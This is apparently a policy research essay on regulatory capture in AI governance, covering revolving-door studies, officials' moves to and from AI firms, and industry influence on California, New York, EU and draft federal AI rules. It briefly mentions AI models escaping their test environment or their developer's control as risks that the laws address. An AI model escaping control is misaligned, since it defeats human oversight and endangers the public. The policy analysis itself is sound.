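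The suspicious view is that an official who hopes to work for a company avoids annoying it, even without a bribe or a conversation. If this is right, officials would be more lenient toward likely employers than toward other companies, especially when those employers are hiring. Their decisions that benefit those employers would also be worse than their other decisions.

The hope of an industry job could also make officials stricter. Companies and law firms may hire former officials for knowing the rules well or having won difficult cases, which would give officials who want those jobs a reason to enforce hard. If so, the toughest officials should be those who go on to employers that value enforcement experience. More officials should also leave for industry when enforcement is strict, because their knowledge is then in demand. But the same incentive might lead officials to favour needlessly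 complicated rules that make their own expertise more valuable.

An engineer who moves from an AI company to a government agency may be the only person there who knows how to test a model, but may also be too sympathetic to former colleagues. If such hires mainly add expertise, they should make fewer mistakes and treat their former employer like any other company.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

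The best evidence for the suspicious account comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies about a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015. Examiners decide whether to grant each patent, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. After two years, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while one with a law degree can earn as much as $160,000 to start at a firm.

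Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's decision as

*y* = *θx* + *η* + *ε*,

where *y* is the patent protection the examiner gives a firm's client and *x* is how much the examiner wants to work for the firm. The other two terms are what the examiner honestly thinks the application deserves. Capture means that *θ* is above zero. The difficulty is that *η* may be linked to *x*. An examiner who admires a firm's work may approve its applications and also want a job there, which would look like favouritism even if *θ* were zero.

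Patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them. The lowest estimate compares how the same examiner treated a future employer and other firms, and adjusts for some firms having higher success rates with all examiners. Examiners couldn't have produced this result by choosing easy applications from firms they liked, because the patent office assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random.

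Several other results make admiration an unlikely explanation. Examiners were also lenient toward firms that never hired them but had offices in the same postcode as the firm that did, granting about 5 percentage points more of their applications. They favoured future employers by an average of 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in years of weak growth. Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they tended to look for work, while those who stayed at the patent office were not. Patents granted to future employers also received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests the inventions were less important.

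### Securities lawyers and bank regulators

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) found nearly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. It traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent left for private law firms. It measured how tough enforcement was by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

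SEC lawyers who left for law firms had collected larger damages in cases that involved damages, but their enforcement records were otherwise similar to their colleagues'. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had collected 28 per cent higher damages, and their cases were 6.8 per cent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 per cent more likely to include a charge against the chief executive. There were also some signs of favouritism, as enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers who later joined these specialist firms worked in Washington, or when the firms already employed many former SEC staff.

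The study covers only cases the SEC brought, but a lawyer could help a future employer's client much more by not bringing a case at all. To check this indirectly, deHaan and colleagues looked at cases with heavy media coverage, which would have been hard to drop, and found no sign that lawyers were softer in those. They also examined lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms and found no systematic difference in their results. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still describes the research on departing SEC staff as inconclusive.

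Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector when and where enforcement was intense, whereas fewer should have left if officials were getting jobs in return for leniency. This fits the idea that banks pay for knowledge of the rules, but it is weaker evidence than the other two studies provide, because it tracks staff moves, not officials' decisions. Banks under pressure may need former regulators whether or not those regulators had been lenient with them. Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve" and accept that it can't rule out favours in individual cases.

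### Why the studies disagree

The patent study compares how an official treats a future employer with how the same official treats other firms, while the SEC study compares the toughness of officials who leave with that of officials who stay. Both findings could be true even if officials at the two agencies behave in the same way. Suppose most officials impose penalties averaging 100,000 dollars, while one who plans to leave imposes 110,000 on other companies but only 90,000 on a future employer. If that employer accounts for one case in twenty, the leaver's average is 109,000, still above the other officials' average despite the favour.

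Something similar seems to happen at the patent office. Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6 to 9 per cent more citations overall than their colleagues' patents. The examiners who left were apparently good at their jobs except when they dealt with firms they might join.

Incentives also differ between the patent office and the SEC. A law firm that files patent applications gains directly when an examiner approves one. A firm that defends companies against the SEC loses little when a government lawyer is hard on another firm's client, and may even get more business. SEC cases are also public, whereas supervisors at the patent office mostly approve junior examiners' decisions without much scrutiny. A literature review on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) found that researchers' conclusions about the revolving door vary by agency.

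In AI policy, an official who tests an unreleased model is much like a patent examiner, because the decision matters a great deal to one possible employer and outsiders can't easily check it. A lawyer who sues a developer under California's SB 53 has more in common with the SEC lawyers. Officials who write the rules are in a third position, and the nearest evidence on them may be a 1986 study by Cohen, which Lucca and colleagues cite. It found that members of the Federal Communications Commission who later worked in the industry voted more in its favour during their final year.

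### Shared views and the selection of officials

An official who never wants a job in industry may still come to see things as the industry does. James Kwak calls this cultural capture and says it works through shared identity, status and personal relationships. Each matters most when the evidence is unclear and officials have to decide whom to trust, as is often the case in AI. Wei and colleagues heard about status more than any other form of cultural capture, in seven of their 17 interviews.

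Cultural capture is hard to document because it involves no explicit bargain. One approach is to look for groups that an agency seldom hires from or loses staff to. According to an article in ProMarket, none of the SEC's upper or middle enforcement managers in January 2020 had worked for lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders, and none of the enforcement lawyers employed in 2015 had left to do that work. If SEC lawyers mix mainly with lawyers who defend companies, they may share those lawyers' idea of a reasonable penalty.

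Administrations of both parties have drawn their AI policy staff and advisers from narrow circles. Jason Matheny, founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, held senior posts in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022, where he brought in Ben Buchanan, also from CSET, to help craft AI policy. A major investor in Anthropic had funded an organisation both men had ties to, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Under Trump, 12 of the 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that openly criticises the industry.

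Lancieri and Zingales call this kind of selection the "Chomsky effect", after Noam Chomsky's account of the mass media in *Manufacturing Consent*. They illustrate it with Chomsky's reply to a journalist who insisted he was free to write what he wanted. Chomsky said the journalist would not have had the job if he had believed something different, but didn't accuse him of censoring himself. Politicians can likewise appoint sincere people whose opinions suit an industry, and nobody then needs to influence them.

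Politicians are entitled to appoint people who agree with them, so Lancieri and Zingales suggest comparing an appointment with what the politician promised voters. It looks like capture if a candidate campaigns against monopolies and then appoints a judge who is soft on them, but not if the candidate promised to be tough on crime and appoints a tough judge.

The venture capitalist David Sacks, whom Trump chose in December 2024 as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, mostly passes this check. The Republican platform had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Fortune (2024) described the appointment as a sign that Trump meant to boost both industries. The check is less useful for Biden's advisers, because AI was hardly an issue in the 2020 campaign. It also can't show whether donors shaped the promise. And a general promise to deregulate doesn't show whether voters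 wanted any particular decision, such as the sale of advanced chips to China.

### The record of AI job moves

Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists 98 senior officials who had joined the AI industry by 3 August 2026. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir. The tracker defines the industry broadly, including chipmakers, consultants and investors. It doesn't count officials who went into other industries, so it can't show that AI companies hired unusually many. Political appointees also had to leave when the presidency changed hands in January 2025, so their departure isn't by itself evidence that they had done favours for companies.

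The Daily Beast describes three people who went from Biden's White House to Anthropic, and Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026) reports that the company later recruited a Republican to its board. MeriTalk covered two moves in the other direction, both appointments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. The table lists selected American federal cases.

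| Date | Move | Decisions within the official's reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | David Sacks, from Craft Ventures to the White House | Chip exports, state AI laws | Fortune |
| March 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, from Biden's administration to Anthropic | Biden's AI policy, early model testing | The Daily Beast |
| By 2025 | Ben Buchanan, from Biden's AI adviser to adviser at Anthropic | Biden's AI policy | The Daily Beast |
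| 2025 | Tarun Chhabra, from the National Security Council to Anthropic | Technology and security policy | The Daily Beast |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, to Anthropic's board | Technology policy before 2021 | Washington Examiner |
| March 2026 | Sacks, from White House adviser to co-chair of the president's science council | Advice to the president | Revolving Door Project |
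| April 2026 | Collin Burns, from Anthropic to head of CAISI, for a few days | None known | MeriTalk |
| April 2026 | Chris Fall, from the non-profit MITRE to head of CAISI | Model testing and standards | MeriTalk |
| By August 2026 | Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker, former defence officials, at OpenAI | Defence policy | Revolving Door Project |
| By August 2026 | Molly Montgomery, former State Department official, at Meta | Relations with Europe | Revolving Door Project |

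In March 2026, Sacks accused Anthropic of having hired the officials behind Biden's AI agenda, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site. He was endorsing the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that those officials had meant to confine AI to a handful of large companies and keep startups out. The most relevant decision is the executive order of October 2023, which introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was the same for every developer, and startups were far below it. No earlier official had set such a threshold, so the order can't be compared with a predecessor's decision. OpenAI has also hired more Biden officials than Anthropic has, which makes it harder to read the order as a favour to one future employer.

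The other hires from government are even weaker evidence. Liddell left the White House in January 2021, before Anthropic existed, so he could not have been courting it. Mulligan now runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, and her contacts may help the company win government contracts, but that is a different concern from a captured safety rule. Hiring former officials doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Anthropic already had Liddell on its board in June 2026. That month, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on the company in a dispute that ended with its Fable and Mythos models being taken down.

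Sacks's case deserves more suspicion because he had a financial interest in the industry while making policy for it. He sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks said the sales had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflict in his firm's investments. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, called his waivers a sham.

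Sacks helped shape the December 2025 executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it for months. The White House had shelved the idea the first few times Sacks proposed it, which suggests that his persistence mattered. His post was new, so the best comparison is with his successor. By June 2026 Sacks had left and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to, and Axios described Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as carrying on their work, including the push for preemption. If Baasch has no investments comparable to Sacks's, money can't fully explain that push, though he had worked closely with both men and may simply share their views.

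Chip exports are a clearer departure from earlier policy. The Revolving Door Project describes Sacks as instrumental in the deal that let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China, sales that both Biden and Trump's first administration had restricted. It adds that he had investments in the company that makes Nvidia's chips. Those investments are a possible motive, but a critic would still need to show that the new policy harmed the public and that Sacks or the chip companies caused it, since the president may have wanted it anyway. A decision that helped companies Sacks had invested in but not their close competitors would be stronger evidence of capture.

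Burns lost the CAISI job within days. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided on someone else. Burns had also worked at OpenAI. A consistent conflict-of-interest rule would be unlikely to exclude a former employee but admit an adviser with hundreds of current investments. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic at the time may better explain the decision.

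His replacement, Fall, had spent his career in government and at MITRE. Fall resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, became acting director. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety evaluations, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics worry that its findings could be softened to please the industry. If they were, the director's past employment would not explain it, since neither Fall nor Raman came to the job from an AI company.

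### Cooling-off periods, recusal and their costs

American officials generally have to stay out of matters that affect their own finances. The main law requiring this is section 208 of title 18, a criminal statute, but the government can waive it. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee cites a March 2025 White House memorandum that gave Sacks a waiver for his work on cryptocurrency.

Sacks was also a special government employee, a temporary status that let him keep working for his firm and drawing pay from it. Such employees may serve at most 130 days in any year. In September 2025 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) published a letter in which eight members of Congress asked how many days he had worked. If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on 25 July. The White House counted only the days he worked for the government and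 had not published the total, so outsiders couldn't check whether he had exceeded the limit.

Cooling-off periods apply after an official leaves office. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined a large law firm, he could not appear before the SEC on behalf of its clients for a year. The watchdog group POGO pointed out that he could still advise them behind the scenes. Such a rule limits how former officials can use their contacts, but it does much less to stop officials from doing favours for a future employer while still in office, because they can start the new job as soon as they leave.

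A ban on taking the job would deal with those favours. Sheila Bair, a former head of the agency that insures American bank deposits, proposed a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they have regulated, PBS reports. But even Tabakovic and Wollmann, whose findings are the best argument for such a ban, warn that it could deter talented people from joining an agency and remove a reason to work hard once there. Banking regulators already struggle to keep staff. Lucca and colleagues found that 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later, and that the best educated left soonest.

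The drawbacks would probably be greater in AI. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, so it can't easily pay people to give up a career in industry. A lifetime ban on working for any developer whose models they had tested would rule out many of the employers who need its staff's skills. Recusal has smaller drawbacks, but it is still awkward because there are so few frontier developers. If five companies had each submitted the same number of models, recusing Burns from decisions about OpenAI and Anthropic would have kept him out of two fifths of the centre's cases.

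Making officials step aside once they start discussing a job with a company would not be enough either. The patent examiners were lenient toward firms that never hired them, so some of the favour probably came before any negotiation. Review by a second official with no ties to the company would help whenever a decision matters to a likely employer. Agencies could also assign cases at random and record who decided each one and where that person worked next. New York's new oversight office could do this from the start, although with so few large developers it might take years to collect enough decisions to compare.

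## When incumbents draft or amend the text

A large developer can shape a law by suggesting its wording, without employing an official who worked on it. This usually leaves better evidence than a job move, because legislatures publish successive versions of a bill and companies often publish the letters they send. But charities, universities and trade unions suggest wording too, and a legislature that ignored all such suggestions would probably write worse laws. Evidence of capture therefore has to show more than that a company asked for a change and got it.

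### Influence and control

In *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking*, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee (2013) defines capture as control of an agency's policy decisions by a limited set of outside people or organisations. Because influence alone is not capture, someone who alleges it must show first that the group influenced the decision, and then that the group controlled it.

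Suppose a company asks an agency to extend a reporting deadline from 30 days to 90, consumer groups object, and the agency settles on 60. The company had influence but not control. It would be fair to call it control if the agency had chosen 90 days and adopted the company's wording on every other disputed point. Yackee applied this test to rules from the US Department of Transportation. A statute is probably harder to control than an agency rule, because a statute normally needs the agreement of two legislative chambers and a governor or president.

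In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (2012), the law professor Sidney Shapiro would put more of the burden on the agency. If an agency consistently adopts policies that regulated companies favour, Shapiro argues, we should presume that it is captured unless the agency and the companies can show that these policies were the best available under the agency's mandate. Shapiro reasons that most regulatory statutes tell agencies to protect the public as far as is reasonable, while regulated companies want rules to be as weak as possible, so a long run of decisions that suit the companies is unlikely to be what the legislature wanted.

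This presumption seems sensible for an agency with a long record, and it avoids asking critics to prove what happened in meetings they didn't attend. It is less useful for the AI laws in dispute. A legislature that has passed one AI safety statute has no series of decisions to examine. The presumption also depends on companies wanting weak rules, which is what people disagree about when they accuse Anthropic of seeking strict ones. It would also make it easy for the losing side in any dispute to allege capture. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, argues from data on 41 Food and Drug Administration rules and guidance documents that people who lose a policy fight apply the label "captured" differently from those who win.

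### How to read a change between drafts

Yackee's test and Carpenter and Moss's definition both require evidence about particular changes. Four questions produce most of it:

1. What changed from one draft to the next?
2. Who asked for the change?
3. What would the text have been if the company had said nothing?
4. Does the change make the law better or worse at its stated purpose?

Anyone with the documents can answer the first question, and the second can often be answered from letters. The third is the hardest. Suppose a company asks for ten amendments and gets six. If legislators had already decided on four of those six because universities and small firms wanted them too, the company can have caused at most two, which its 60 per cent success rate doesn't show.

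Even an agency's citation of a public comment is weak evidence that the comment changed the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two thirds of the places where agencies cited a public comment, they had not changed the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court.

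The fourth question separates capture from good advice. If a company points out that a clause would ban harmless research and the legislature fixes the clause, the company has influenced the law and improved it.

### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letter

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to California legislators that it would support SB 1047 if they amended it. It asked them to bar the state from penalising a developer's safety practices before any harm had occurred, except in narrow cases such as an imminent catastrophe. It also asked them to drop a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a requirement that cloud companies check the identity of customers who bought very large amounts of computing power.

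In mid-August the Assembly's appropriations committee removed the Frontier Model Division and limited the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before harm occurred, but kept the duty on cloud companies. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. A week later Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

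This is good evidence that Anthropic had influence. The committee made changes that Anthropic had asked for, within weeks of the letter, and Wiener, the bill's author, named the company when he explained them. It is much weaker evidence of how much of the change Anthropic caused, because Wiener also mentioned many others, and a bill that needed the governor's signature would probably have been softened anyway. Anthropic did not control the text, since it failed to get the cloud duty removed, and Newsom vetoed the bill.

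It is harder to say whether the changes served the public. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so a regulator that prescribed them too early might lock in bad ones. It preferred to let developers write their own plans and hold them liable if a poor plan led to disaster. But liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, which the bill was meant to prevent. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion in damage can pay for a tenth of it at most. The limit on early enforcement therefore probably made the bill worse at preventing such disasters. The loss of the Frontier Model Division mattered less because the bill kept other state oversight.

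These amendments reduced the duties of every covered developer, and none would have burdened Anthropic's rivals. They therefore don't support the common charge that Anthropic was using SB 1047 to keep competitors out. Critics who think Anthropic weakened the bill have a better case.

### SB 53 and the expert report

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice on frontier AI. Their June 2025 report favoured disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment. Wiener then expanded SB 53 to follow much of this advice. The report is a useful baseline for judging later versions of the bill because it sets out a public purpose that no AI company wrote.

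Winshell (2025), in the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill and that legislators traded away safety and liability provisions. The July text would have required large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030, but the final law does not. The final law also omits the Attorney General's power to adjust its coverage.

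According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protections. The final text protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers that a model has escaped its test environment may therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which is less suited to reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

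OpenAI's part is easier to trace because it published a letter to Newsom in August 2025. The company asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains only a much narrower version, which lets state officials accept safety incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. OpenAI may have influenced that clause, but it didn't get what it asked for. The clause also has a reasonable purpose, since reporting the same incident twice doesn't improve safety.

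Removing the audit requirement is harder to defend. The experts had recommended outside assessment, so the removal moved the law away from its baseline. The requirement wasn't due to start until 2030, which left time to train auditors if legislators thought too few competent ones existed. Illinois enacted yearly audits the year after SB 53 passed, and California itself passed laws on independent verification in 2026. This suggests that audits were feasible and that industry opposition delayed them. The removal is the strongest sign of weak capture in SB 53's history, although a critic would still need to show which companies opposed the audit and whether their opposition was decisive.

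### New York's changes to the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it, and Hochul used this power to rewrite much of the Act before it took effect. Technology trade groups had lobbied against the original version.

The June text prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The agreed version removed that prohibition and relied mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports. It also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum first fine fell from 0.1 per cent of revenue to 0.01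 per cent.

The amendments also strengthened the law in one respect by creating the oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Both choices suggest that the governor did not simply adopt the industry's wishes.

Much of the new wording came from SB 53. One defense of this is that it saves developers from learning two sets of definitions, and it also makes direct copying from a company less likely. But SB 53 had already lost provisions under industry pressure, so copying it may have carried that influence into New York even if no company suggested the wording. A drafting history that starts with the first New York text can miss this influence. To find it, a researcher would have to trace each borrowed clause back to California and ask who shaped it there.

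Removing the ban on unreasonably risky releases probably made the Act worse at preventing catastrophes, because the ban was the provision that could have stopped a release. Developers could reasonably complain that "unreasonable risk" was vague, but legislators could have defined it or asked the new office to do so. The lower fines are easier to explain by the industry's interests than by any public purpose. The public record shows that both the governor and companies wanted a weaker text, but not how much the companies changed her mind.

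### Privileged access to the European Code

In the European Union, by contrast, independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and nearly a thousand organisations and individuals took part. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed in July 2025.

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl alleged that large AI companies had privileged access. Companies that provide the models had their own workshops with the chairs who led the drafting, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. The groups argued that this helped the industry weaken the Code.

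The Commission replied that the providers were the Code's main addressees and would have to carry out its measures, so the experts needed to hear from them whether those measures were practical. It also promised to share summaries of the workshops with the other participants. The need to check practicality justifies some extra meetings, but it doesn't explain why people who study the harms had fewer chances to question the companies' answers. Someone who only reads a summary can't question a company when it claims that a test is impossible.

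Access is only an opportunity for influence, so the important evidence is in the drafts. The clearest change concerns large-scale discrimination, which early drafts included among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for possible consideration, and the final Code kept four risks that every signatory has to address: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested.

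Large developers preferred a shorter list, so the change is consistent with the charge. But the experts could also have narrowed the list for a legal reason, without any pressure. The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and even a fairly simple model can discriminate when an employer uses it to sort job applications. To decide between these explanations, one would want the full workshop minutes and to know whether the experts or the providers proposed the change first. Corporate Europe Observatory showed that access was unequal, which is a good reason to demand those records, but it did not show that the providers controlled the text.

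### The draft that Anthropic circulated

In all four histories, somebody else wrote the original text. Anthropic itself wrote the draft federal bill that *Politico* published on 16 October 2026. The bill's critics compared it mainly with the FRONTIER Act.

In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published the draft that became the FRONTIER Act and asked for comments (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). They introduced the bill on 23 July with four cosponsors, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Anthropic gave its draft to a few congressional offices in confidence. Companies do this routinely, but the public could compare the two drafts only because somebody leaked Anthropic's.

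| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must meet standards and obtain a licence | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | Easier than under Anthropic's draft, according to critics | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
| Harm covered | National standards for assessing catastrophic risk | Blocking only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
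| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly preempted | Mostly preempted, and states may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| Security, escapes and automated AI research | Weaker, according to Hashim | Stronger, according to Hashim |

Both texts require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Stanciuc reports that under Anthropic's draft, a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and the evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But the draft sets no standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

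Bullock's point is strong. If a strict evaluator charges $5 million and a lenient one $500,000, and both satisfy the law, a developer has an obvious reason to hire the lenient one. A rule against paying for a particular result doesn't remove this reason, because evaluators know that a reputation for leniency brings in customers. A respectable argument against licences is that they could leave only a few expensive firms in the auditing business. But Congress could set minimum standards without requiring licences. The argument against licences therefore doesn't explain why the draft, according to Hashim, would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

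Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model and make a detailed case separate from anything an evaluator had said. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

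Suppose a model has a one in twenty chance of causing $40 billion in damage, and blocking it for a month would cost its developer and users $500 million. The expected damage is $2 billion, so a judge who weighed both sides would block the model, but one who looked mainly at the cost of blocking might not. Calvin's objection may be slightly overstated, because the department would already have to prove a catastrophic risk to get an order, and a judge would be unlikely to ignore it. The requirement that the risk be imminent seems a more serious problem. A one in twenty chance might not qualify, even though most people would consider it a high risk.

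Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial enough that courts should guard against its abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace or chemical dangers, and accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz answered that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because an AI disaster may be impossible to undo. He pointed out that officials can get a temporary court order against an imminent workplace danger without first notifying the employer.

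Anthropic had a particular reason to want a court involved, because the federal government had forced its Fable and Mythos models offline in June. Anthropic's draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. Protection from arbitrary officials is in the public interest as well as Anthropic's, and it would cover Anthropic's rivals equally. But Congress could provide it with less risk to the public by allowing a short emergency order and requiring the government to defend that order in court within days. Anthropic's recent experience explains the draft's choice of the slower method better than safety does.

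**Harm thresholds.** Cimino defended the figures of $1 billion and 50 people by pointing out that Anthropic had taken them from California's SB 53. This only partly answers the criticism, because SB 53 uses the figures to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must plan for and describe, whereas the draft uses them to limit when the government may stop a model. A company that plans for disasters above the thresholds will often prevent smaller ones too, but a court that may act only above them can do nothing about an imminent attack expected to cause $900 million in damage and injure 40 people.

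The draft adds that the harm must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mowshowitz wrote that the thresholds had always been a compromise between worried people and the industry, and that events such as the Hugging Face break-in had since changed the balance. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also said the threshold would not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools. The claim about other tools is hard to reconcile with a clause that stops other agencies from suspending a model.

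Both texts would preempt state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but not child safety laws. Anthropic's draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than it is today.

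We can judge this by Anthropic's own standard. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework on which the company based the draft, opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework, and said that any preemption should be "surgical". Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was too imprecise and promised to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also noted that the draft preserved state laws on whistleblowers and liability, and that some members of Congress would not support any bill without limits on state regulation.

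That last point is a fair description of politics, but it doesn't explain why the company offered the limits before getting a strong federal law in return. Hashim adds that neither the states nor the Commerce Department could then tighten the rules, which would leave only Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, said a law that overrides state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

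### Amodei's account

Anthropic's explanations changed over two months. A spokesperson first told *Politico* that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", a remark that TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) repeats. Cimino then defended the general approach and promised revisions. On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the text. According to EconoTimes, he said that congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and that his team went beyond that request by turning concepts into a complete document with preemption language that was too broad. He said the company's position on regulation had not changed.

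If this is accurate, it weakens the claim that Amodei personally planned to trade safety for profit, but it does much less to clear the company. Carpenter and Moss's definition concerns the intent and action of an industry, and a company acts through its staff. Cimino called the draft a translation of the company's framework, which doesn't suggest that his team thought it was exceeding instructions. Even if Congress requested the draft, the company would still have chosen what went into it.

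The innocent explanation is that a policy team wrote a bill it thought could pass and took too little care over the details. The bill's better provisions on security, escapes and automated AI research give this some support. The less innocent explanation is that the team protected its employer wherever the text gave the government power over developers. The most criticized clauses mostly fit this explanation, including some that had easy and safer alternatives. This is reasonable evidence that the proposal was self-interested, but not of capture, because Congress has not adopted any of it.

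Because the draft leaked, anyone can compare Anthropic's wording with later bills. Suppose Congress amends the FRONTIER Act so that evaluators only have to register, or so that courts must decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department. If the amendment shared an unusual phrase with Anthropic's draft, that would be good evidence of influence. If Congress adopted both clauses over the objections of the bill's sponsors and the safety groups, Yackee's second condition would also start to look satisfied.

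### Information capture

Companies can also influence a rule through the information they give officials. In a 2010 article, the law professor Wendy Wagner called one form of this "information capture". American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they overlook an important one. Well-resourced companies can therefore submit huge amounts of technical material, which officials must read and smaller groups cannot afford to answer. Eventually the companies may be the only participants left.

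This can work even when officials are neither corrupt nor lazy. Shapiro argues that an agency may sincerely want to protect the public and still adopt policies that industry favours, because companies dominate the information it sees. If each submission takes five hours to read, an agency with a hundred hours for comments can read ten from each of two sides. If one side sends thirty instead, the agency must skip much of the evidence, find more staff or delay the rule, and the company may have wanted the delay.

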